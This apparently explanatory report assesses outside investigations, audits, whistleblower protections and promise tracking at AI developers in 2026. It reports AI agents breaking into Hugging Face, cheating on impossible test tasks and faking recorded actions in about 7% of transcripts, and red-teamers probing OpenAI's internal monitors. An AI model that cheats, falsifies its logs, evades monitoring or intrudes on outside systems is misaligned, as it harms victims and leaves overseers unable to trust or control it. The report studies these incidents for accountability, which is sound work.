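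Congress has been reluctant to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. Companies have sought federal rules that would replace some state ones. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override some state laws. According to The Next Web, Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

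Anyone assessing such a bill should check whether it overrides only laws written for AI or also general consumer law. A bill that overrides only AI laws could end developers' duty in California and New York to publish and follow a safety framework, but leave the main claims in Bonta's suit intact. A broader bill could also stop states from suing developers for deceiving the public about safety.

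## Judging an outside investigation, test or audit

Courts and regulators can force a developer to open its records, but so far the developer has invited most of the outsiders who have seen them. It can then tell lawmakers and customers that independent experts have examined the problem. That claim may be true even if the developer chose which records the experts read, or cut the best evidence from what they published. Readers should find out what terms an outsider worked under before relying on the findings.

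### Tests, investigations and audits

People often use these words interchangeably, but each kind of check answers a different question.

| Check | Question | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | What does this model or safeguard do under set conditions? | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release | What happens under other conditions |
| Investigation | What happened in this incident, and why? | The METR and Redwood report on the Hugging Face break-in | Whether it has happened elsewhere |
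| Audit | Did the company comply with a stated standard? | An accountant's SOC 2 examination | Whether the standard is any good |

A sound test can still miss an important danger. Testing a model on one task at a time reveals little about what hundreds of copies will do once they come into contact. METR published a summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol test on June 26, according to its *Updates*. About two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 5% of those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and nearly all the rest on an unreleased model.

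Outsiders can test safeguards as well as models. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Their results are a reason to doubt that the monitors would catch a model that hid its intentions. They don't refute OpenAI's August claim that its current monitors would have caught the July break-in, because the July agents wrote openly about what they were doing, while the testers were trying to beat the monitors.

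Calling an outside investigation an audit can give a company too much credit. In a September letter to OpenAI (Capitol Releases, 2026), a senator asked whether the company had restricted information for "METR and Redwood's independent audit". Nobody had given the investigators a standard to check OpenAI against, so their work wasn't an audit. If OpenAI had broken its own safety framework before the test, the investigators would have had no mandate to report it.

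### Six questions about the terms

| Question | Reassuring answer | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the outsider? | A regulator, or independent board members | The managers whose work is under review |
| Who paid? | Donors, or the company at a fee fixed in advance | The company, with more work likely if it is pleased |
| What period and material could the outsider see? | Whatever the outsider asked for | Only what the company selected |
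| Who could redact? | The company, from an agreed list of secrets | The company, with no duty to admit the cuts |
| Who decided on publication? | The outsider | The company, after reading the findings |
| What could the outsider not establish? | A specific list | No limits stated |

Every outside check has limits, so an outsider who lists none either didn't look for them or wasn't free to mention them. A long list of limits is therefore no reason to mark a report down on the last question, even though it can make the report look weaker than one that lists none.

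The next table applies the questions to METR's two most important checks of 2026. Wijk and colleagues themselves set out the terms of the OpenAI investigation, but many details about Anthropic come from a news article, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| | OpenAI: the break-in (August) | Anthropic: speed of research (November) |
|---|---|---|
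| Choice of outsider | OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood | Anthropic gave METR access |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models | None, but free use of Anthropic's models |
| Time | Three people for six days | About two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks |
| Material | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and talks with nine researchers | Internal data and about fifteen interviews |
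| Power to redact | OpenAI, for anything non-public | Anthropic, for anything non-public |
| Important cuts | None, except where the report notes them | Most of the most informative evidence |
| Not established | Whether the AI model that helped with the analysis misled them | Exactly how much of the speed-up AI caused |

On the earlier scale of 0 to 4, claims that rest on either check score 2, because the company decided whom to let in.

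### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misconduct. That question was fair, because the people who wrote the test estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way, and the investigators found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. It was also the question most likely to produce an answer that helped OpenAI, since the answer could shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

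The agreement left out most of what lawmakers wanted to know. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intruders got, whether similar incidents had happened before, or whether the planned fixes would help. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out or check its claims. OpenAI can therefore cite the investigation as evidence of what the agents did, but not to support its promise that the problem is now under control.

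Their report also resolves a disagreement between Representative Casar's and Senator Blumenthal's letters about which dates the investigators could examine. OpenAI set the longer period, June 26 to July 13, as Casar wrote, but almost all the records the investigators read dated from July 7 or later.

The choice of records mattered as much as the dates. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample over-represents agents that attacked and can miss agents that only talked. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice, and in mid-August it gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. The investigators wrote that both return visits led them to expand and revise the report significantly. Until the third visit, for example, they thought the name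 of the agent that coordinated much of the cheating referred to a phase of a project. They might have published that mistake if OpenAI had held them to the two days it first planned.

They also tested whether the second set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This kind of cross-check is worth looking for in any outside report, though here OpenAI had supplied both sets of records.

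In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded actions or results. The investigators found only small trials, but they couldn't rule out subtler fakes. A developer could therefore hand over complete logs in good faith and still pass on false evidence. In October, METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as other critical security systems.

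The investigators had far too much text to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the attackers ran on. It wrote well over a thousand pages, made errors that they missed for some time, and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They rightly argued that the work would have been impossible in the time without AI, but they could have reduced the risk of being misled by repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model. They could have run an open model on OpenAI's own computers to keep the transcripts from its rivals.

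In the redaction statement at the top of their report, the investigators wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." The noted cuts included most of the agents' raw reasoning. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of it, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. That cut is harder to judge because the training may partly explain what the model did.

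#### The critics and the investigators

Casar complained that OpenAI had picked its own investigators and supervised their access. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compared the case to a plane crash, arguing that the public would be furious if a manufacturer limited the scope of a crash investigation in this way (Fortune, 2026). In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, a government agency, decides what such an investigation covers. Manufacturers supply evidence and expertise but don't write the conclusions. Fortune's article called for an AI regulator with similar power to compel cooperation.

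Some facts count in OpenAI's favor. One of the three investigators had publicly listed 13 points for OpenAI to look into, so the company hadn't chosen only friendly investigators. Money probably wasn't a serious conflict of interest either. METR is funded by donations and had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so $400,000 in computing credits was a small sum to it.

METR needs access more than money. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. This unusually candid admission is the best argument for Wildeford's position, because an investigator with legal powers does not depend on being invited back.

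The investigators thought the access was well worth having. They praised OpenAI for sharing unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still running, and for letting them use its model fast enough to analyze so much text. Their findings support that view, because they corrected the account of the agents' motives that OpenAI had given in July. A regulator might have asked better questions, but it might also have published much later. The California attorney general has subpoena power and still complains of getting little from OpenAI.

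### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff spent roughly 140 working days on the Anthropic assessment, compared with 18 on OpenAI's premises. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, so they include fixing a known bug but not choosing which research project to pursue.

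The public part of the evidence is a combined score from many standard tests. METR found that this score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Overall, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

That range matters because Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for automated research at a doubling. An outsider with eleven weeks of access still could not establish whether the company had reached it. News readers might not have known this, because the summary of an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), gave the speed as "around twice" that of a year ago, without the range or the restriction to well-specified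 tasks.

METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the speed-up by putting it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR could make this criticism only because it had read the private version of the report.

#### Conclusions without the evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose that material had been cut and whether its conclusions depended on that material. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

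Since readers can't examine the evidence, they have to judge METR by its record, which is good. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much more access, which counts in Anthropic's favor.

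A careful reader could still learn a lot from the redacted version. On November 6, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She works at METR and had investigated OpenAI, but she took no part in the Anthropic assessment and had not seen the full text. Four days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, although it based this on what it expected from future models.

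Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the assessment and suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. METR published a table of the important evidence it could not discuss, so committee staff could begin by asking to read only those items in a secure room. They might start with the analysis of bottlenecks that Anthropic cut, because it bears on whether the acceleration will continue.

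#### How the terms changed

METR's terms at Anthropic improved during the autumn. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, the reviewers had only the company's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a veto can mislead the public even when every published review is uncut, because nobody outside hears about the blocked ones, and a reader who sees four favorable reviews can't tell whether a fifth was blocked.

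Those reviewers had started work under older terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Six people received it, and Anthropic has no veto over the risk analyses they publish, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company can still require them to redact sensitive findings. The November assessment suggests that this remaining power matters most.

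### Tests that need no invitation

Anyone who can buy access to a released model can test it, and the developer does not control the questions or the results. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
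| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These figures are useful because one outsider gave every model the same tasks, so no company could choose a test that favored its own model. They also show why a buyer should ask about the exact product. Google applies the same safety framework to both of its models in the table, yet one cheated about eight times as often as the other.

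An average can hide a serious weakness. If Gray Swan ran each scenario equally often, a score of 4% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in all of them, or that it cheats every time in one and never in the other 24. In the second case, a customer whose work resembled that one scenario would have a very unreliable agent. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a business that gives an agent 10,000 tasks a day would see 80 cases of cheating a day, if its tasks were like those in the test.

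The tracker can't cover models that a developer uses only internally, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A low rate of cheating also doesn't show that a model would refuse to help with a weapon. Developers can train their models to pass the scenarios if they become known, but readers can't judge whether secret scenarios are fair. Gray Swan also has an AI security business, so it has some interest in people worrying about the results. The ranking still has some use despite these limits, particularly when the gaps are as wide as these.

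### Government testers

Government institutes are partway between investigators whom developers invite and testers who need no permission. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests models before and after release, but it needs developers' agreement to get access to unreleased ones. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In late 2024 the two institutes (the American one then had a different name) jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published the results.

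Such institutes don't need a developer's money, and they can draw on government weapons experts whose knowledge is secret. They can also contradict a company quickly. No outsider did more that summer to correct a developer's explanation than the British institute, which contradicted Anthropic five days after the company blamed its models' intrusions mainly on a misconfigured test.

But governments have their own interests. In September 2025 the American center published a test of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks as agents built on leading American models. The commerce secretary presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance. The finding may well be right, but an agency with that motive should publish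 enough detail for others to repeat the test.

Secrecy is a bigger problem with the American pre-release reviews, because the administration won't disclose how they work. If a developer cites a government test, the most useful questions are whether the institute tested the version now on sale and whether it could publish a bad result without the company's consent.

European rules go somewhat further. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must generally bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The AI Office can also demand access to a model for its own evaluation, and a claim the office can check this way scores 3.

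### What the Accord's audits would need

The six companies that signed the White House Accord have until December 31 to hire external auditors. The companies' own minimum standards aren't due until a month later, but auditors can use the companies' safety frameworks instead. California already requires large developers to publish and follow these frameworks, so an auditor could check whether a company did everything its framework required for its latest release. California's lawmakers considered requiring annual audits from 2030, but dropped the idea before they passed SB 53.

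In 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest as a baseline for frontier developers and the next level up as an early goal for the most advanced developers. At that second level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the whole organization. METR's autumn work at Anthropic came close to this level of access but covered only one question.

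Someone other than the managers under review should choose the auditor. Since 2002, American law has given that job at listed companies to a committee of independent directors. The Accord already calls for an independent board committee, which could also choose the safety auditors.

An auditor's independence also depends on its other business. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It named three outside evaluators: METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also earns money by helping its clients adopt Claude, and a damaging report could reduce that income. This doesn't disqualify Accenture from every task, but Anthropic should explain how Accenture separates its evaluation work from its consulting on Claude.

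Auditors need skill and good methods as well as access. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made this point about METR's new access and stressed the importance of tests that others can repeat. The auditor should also pick the sample. The first transcripts OpenAI chose for its investigators show how much can depend on who picks it.

If a client keeps financial auditors from seeing enough evidence, they must qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and AI auditors could adopt the same rule. Financial auditors don't publish most of their evidence either, so redactions alone don't make an audit worthless. But in the United States, a public board inspects samples of their files and can bar those who do bad work. No one does this for AI audits. If someone did, readers would not have to take METR's word for what Anthropic redacted.

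The work is expensive but feasible, though finding enough people with the right skills may be harder than paying them. At the pace of METR's Anthropic assessment, investigating one question at each of the six companies would take one person about 165 weeks, or a little over three years. Investigating ten questions at each would take a team of about 32 people one year.

Scheduled audits won't explain a sudden accident, so companies also need a plan for investigating one. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations of root causes. These would try to trace a model's misconduct to particular training runs, find out whether it appeared suddenly, and judge whether the developer's fixes address the cause. Investigators would need to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behavior, read complete transcripts and interview staff. The team at OpenAI could do only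 some of this. It could not run the main model, and its scope excluded the effects of training.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first one to establish the basic facts. A company could commit to both before its next accident, in words like these:

> If one of our models enters another organization's systems without permission, the independent members of our board will appoint an outside investigator within ten days. The investigator will decide which questions to ask and which dates to cover, and may run any model involved. We will not be able to veto publication. We may remove secrets from the report, but the investigator may describe each cut and show the full text to a regulator.

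Companies would resist the second and third sentences most, because they would be giving up control before they knew what an investigator might find.

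## What employees can say, and what happens when they do

Employees work with a developer's systems all year, while outside investigators usually have a few days or weeks to see the records the developer agrees to show them. Employees know which monitors nobody switched on and whether managers act on warnings. The public learned from OpenAI's employees, not from the company, that executives had heard complaints about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in.

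How a company treats those employees also helps outsiders judge its other assurances. If a developer says that anyone on its staff can stop a dangerous test, there is little reason to believe it if the last person who tried lost their job. Outsiders can't easily tell whether employees are afraid to complain, since nobody may be complaining either because there are no problems or because the company has frightened its staff.

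Employees can also be wrong. Someone on one team may not know that another team has already fixed a problem they report. Some have grudges, and many own shares that could lose value if they speak up. Staff also have good reason to keep some secrets, such as how to get past a monitor. Their accounts, like company statements, mix facts, opinions and predictions, and a reader can separate these in the same way.

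### The warnings before July

On September 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives months before the break-in, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the article's opening paragraphs, which Marcus reproduces, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said OpenAI added no safeguards as a result.

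The reporters had seen the messages, so there is good evidence that the exchange took place. The claim that nothing changed depends more on the employees' word. According to a Chinese account of the story, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company took every safety concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting concerns, but recognized that it needed to improve faster. In that account, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange.

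In August, OpenAI admitted that it wasn't running its reasoning monitors on the tests that led to the break-in, which supports the employees on the main point. This doesn't prove that heeding their emails would have prevented the attack, because the published accounts don't show that the employees were writing about those tests. Large companies also receive many warnings that don't come true, and after an accident reporters look for the ones that did.

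Outsiders who reported security flaws to OpenAI had similar trouble. According to 凤凰网, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI in July that it had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, mocked the firm's efforts in a shared channel but later apologized, and OpenAI paid a $6,500 reward. In September, the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations on a compromised device. OpenAI had a reporting channel, as Pusateri said, but the report sat in the official queue until one of the foundation's analysts contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500.

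### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same week as the New York Times story. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and had co-written the 2020 report on verifiable claims.

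The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on October 1. OpenAI told the newspaper that the three fired employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

On October 8 the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking information for a September article about designs that would make models harder to monitor, and argued that the article had damaged their work. They had also heard a rumor about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

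Their individual accounts are more specific than anything OpenAI has published:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, given orally and not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported an accidental click within minutes |
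| Balesni | No specific reason reported | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

OpenAI replied the next day that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations. It did not say what the violations were or link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

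Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) later reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin reports that the company had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Greenblatt and two other outsiders had investigated the break-in at OpenAI's invitation, so at least Korbak and Balesni had an obvious reason to be in touch with him. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

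Disappearing messages make this dispute harder to settle. Many people who work on security use them by habit, but once the messages are deleted, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether someone leaked a secret.

OpenAI had good reason to worry about leaks. A leaked model design could help a rival, and Free Press Journal notes that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The company may be unable to publish its evidence without revealing the secret itself. But it could show the evidence to an outside lawyer, who could say publicly whether it supported the dismissals.

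Nobody outside OpenAI has established what information left the company, whether a written rule forbade sharing it, or whether colleagues had done the same and kept their jobs. Both sides may be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against people who caused it less trouble. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated others who used disappearing messages with outside experts. House Democrats asked about related points in their October letter.

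In an earlier, somewhat similar case, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that he had earlier annoyed management by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied firing him over the memo. Two disputed cases don't prove a pattern, but a safety researcher at OpenAI could reasonably conclude that sharing documents with outsiders would put their job at risk.

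Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. At least some of that work went on, since testers from METR and Redwood attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring in October. The researchers also asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. A rule like this invented one might have protected both sides:

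> Staff assigned to an outside investigation may discuss anything on the attached list with the named investigators. They must use company accounts, which keep all messages for two years. If we believe someone has broken this rule, we will explain why to them in writing, and an independent director will hear their answer before we decide what to do.

### A resignation and a petition

Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after four months as a researcher there. On September 8, 2026, he announced on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade." He gave up his equity, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI could cause human extinction within the next few years. They used their own names, which suggests they didn't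 expect to be fired for it.

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Their proposals varied widely:

- Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was promoting a bipartisan bill that would require a "kill switch" in AI systems.
- Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
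- Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI.
- Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.

Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November election. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to create a select committee if his party won. It did win, so he will have to decide in the new year. Some Democrats were unconvinced. One senior committee member told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and added that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of those who make them.

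Coxon gave up equity, which is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. He made a prediction and described his colleagues' beliefs, and a lawmaker can't learn from either whether Anthropic has broken a promise or run an unsafe test. The OpenAI emails were much less dramatic, but they are more useful to an investigator because a committee could demand copies and question the recipients.

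OpenAI employees have also spoken up as a group. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them were among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that popularized Wang's term "pacing" for managing the speed of AI development. They are a minority of OpenAI's several thousand employees, but too many to dismiss as a few malcontents. The petition's size also protects them, since a company can fire three people much more easily than 394. The petition is evidence of what they want, but not of whether any particular safeguard works.

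### What contracts and laws allow

AI companies have two main kinds of contract that keep staff quiet. A non-disclosure agreement protects confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it reveals no secrets. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing equity they had already earned. Those who signed couldn't reveal that the agreement existed. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the terms. Within days, the company dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticize each other.

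This episode is a reason not to read much into the earlier silence of former OpenAI staff. Before May 2024, an outsider might have taken their lack of criticism as a good sign, without knowing that they could lose money by speaking. Other complaints followed. In August 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the letter, a senator asked OpenAI for records on non-disclosure agreements that allegedly kept staff from taking safety concerns to regulators.

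California's SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish or silence covered employees who reasonably believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53's other rules. They may report this to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

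The protection is strongest in court. Suppose an engineer warns her manager that a test violates the company's published framework, and three weeks later the company fires her for using a private phone at work. If she shows that her warning probably contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Records showing that it had fired others for using private phones would help its case. If half the office used private phones and the company fired only her, it would probably lose.

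But SB 53 might not help the three OpenAI researchers. The law doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists among the people an employee may tell, so if OpenAI fired the three for what they told METR or Greenblatt, this part of the law probably wouldn't apply. It could apply if they also warned their superiors about a catastrophic risk and OpenAI punished them for that. The three mainly claim that they were doing their jobs, not that they were blowing the whistle, though House Democrats called them "apparent whistleblowers".

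No federal law is designed specifically for AI whistleblowers. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bipartisan bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would let employees and contractors report dangers to Congress and federal agencies, and those who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay. Unless Congress passes the bill before early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Existing securities law gives some protection to staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If Anthropic goes public, this could cover an employee who reports that the company has lied to investors about safety.

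Companies also make their own promises. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, bans retaliation and gives staff an anonymous hotline. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report violations of that policy and said it would not use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns. Such promises are hard to test because outsiders rarely learn about a complaint unless it goes badly.

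### Four questions for a whistleblowing policy

The table below can be used to test any developer's policy. Its last column gives the minimum that SB 53 requires of large developers.

| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer | Minimum under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Everyone who works there, including contractors, and former staff | "Employees", with no definition | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |
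| Which outside bodies may they tell? | Named regulators, lawmakers and at least one expert body | "The appropriate authorities" | The state attorney general and federal authorities |
| Who investigates? | Someone outside the reporting line, who answers to independent directors | The manager responsible for the problem | The company, which must also report to its officers and directors every quarter |
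| Is there a remedy for retaliation? | An independent person can restore the employee's job and equity | "We do not tolerate retaliation" | The employee can sue, and recover legal fees by winning |

The third question would have mattered most to the two OpenAI employees who wrote about monitoring because, by their account, the people who answered them also wanted the models released on time. An investigator without a launch date to meet might still have let the tests continue, but would have had less reason to do so.

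A reader can also ask how many reports employees made last year, how many of those led to a change, and how many of the employees who made them still work at the company. The company can publish these totals without naming anyone. If a developer with thousands of employees says it received no reports, its staff most likely don't know about the channel or don't trust it.

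## Keeping a record of promises: which were kept, changed or dropped

Employees may know whether their company has kept a safety promise, but outsiders usually have to work it out from dated documents, and few try. Reporters cover a promise when a company announces it, but the deadline passes months later, when they have turned to other stories and the company may have rewritten the page where it made the promise.

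### How to keep the ledger

A spreadsheet with one row per promise is enough, with columns for the exact words, the date, the deadline, the evidence and the status. The exact words and a saved copy of the page are worth keeping because a small edit can change a promise, as when "auditor or evaluator" in the Accord became "auditor" in December. If a promise has no deadline, the person keeping the record can choose a date to check it again and note that the company didn't set that date.

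Five statuses cover most cases:

| Status | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The company did what it said, on time | On August 18, 2026, OpenAI promised a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in "in the coming weeks", and published it on August 26 |
| Late | It did so after the deadline | xAI owed a safety framework in February 2025 and published a full one that August |
| Changed | It replaced the promise with a different one | Anthropic used to promise to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough, and now promises to delay only in some cases |
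| Dropped | It withdrew the promise or acted against it | OpenAI's framework stopped covering persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025 |
| Impossible to tell | Only the company has the evidence | OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research |

People will disagree about some entries. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher counts Anthropic's promise as dropped. She writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog group that filed two complaints against OpenAI and runs Watchtower, a public tracker of such changes. When a promise's status is debatable, it helps to show the old and new wording side by side and let readers decide.

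The evidence column should show who produced the evidence, since "kept" means less if the company is the only source. The ledger also shouldn't be reduced to a single percentage, because a company that keeps nine easy promises and drops the one that would have delayed a product would score 90%.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined a year later. They promised to attack their own models in search of flaws, share information about risks, and protect their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, research social risks, and use AI on problems such as climate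 change.

The September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* set no deadlines. Its promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the company's best at the time. The companies intended the promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". California's SB 53 now covers some of the same issues, so a company could argue that part of its pledge has expired, and the text names no one to decide whether it has.

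Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. For example, they divided the promise about social risks into four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

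The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

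These scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. A company with strong weight security scores zero if it publishes nothing about it, and a company can score full marks by describing protections that don't work. The signatories had promised to publish reports on their models, but not proof that they had kept their other promises. A record of promises should therefore mark most of the zeros as "impossible to tell". The need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse the zeros on weight security, because at least one company met each of those indicators. The others could probably have said more without helping thieves.

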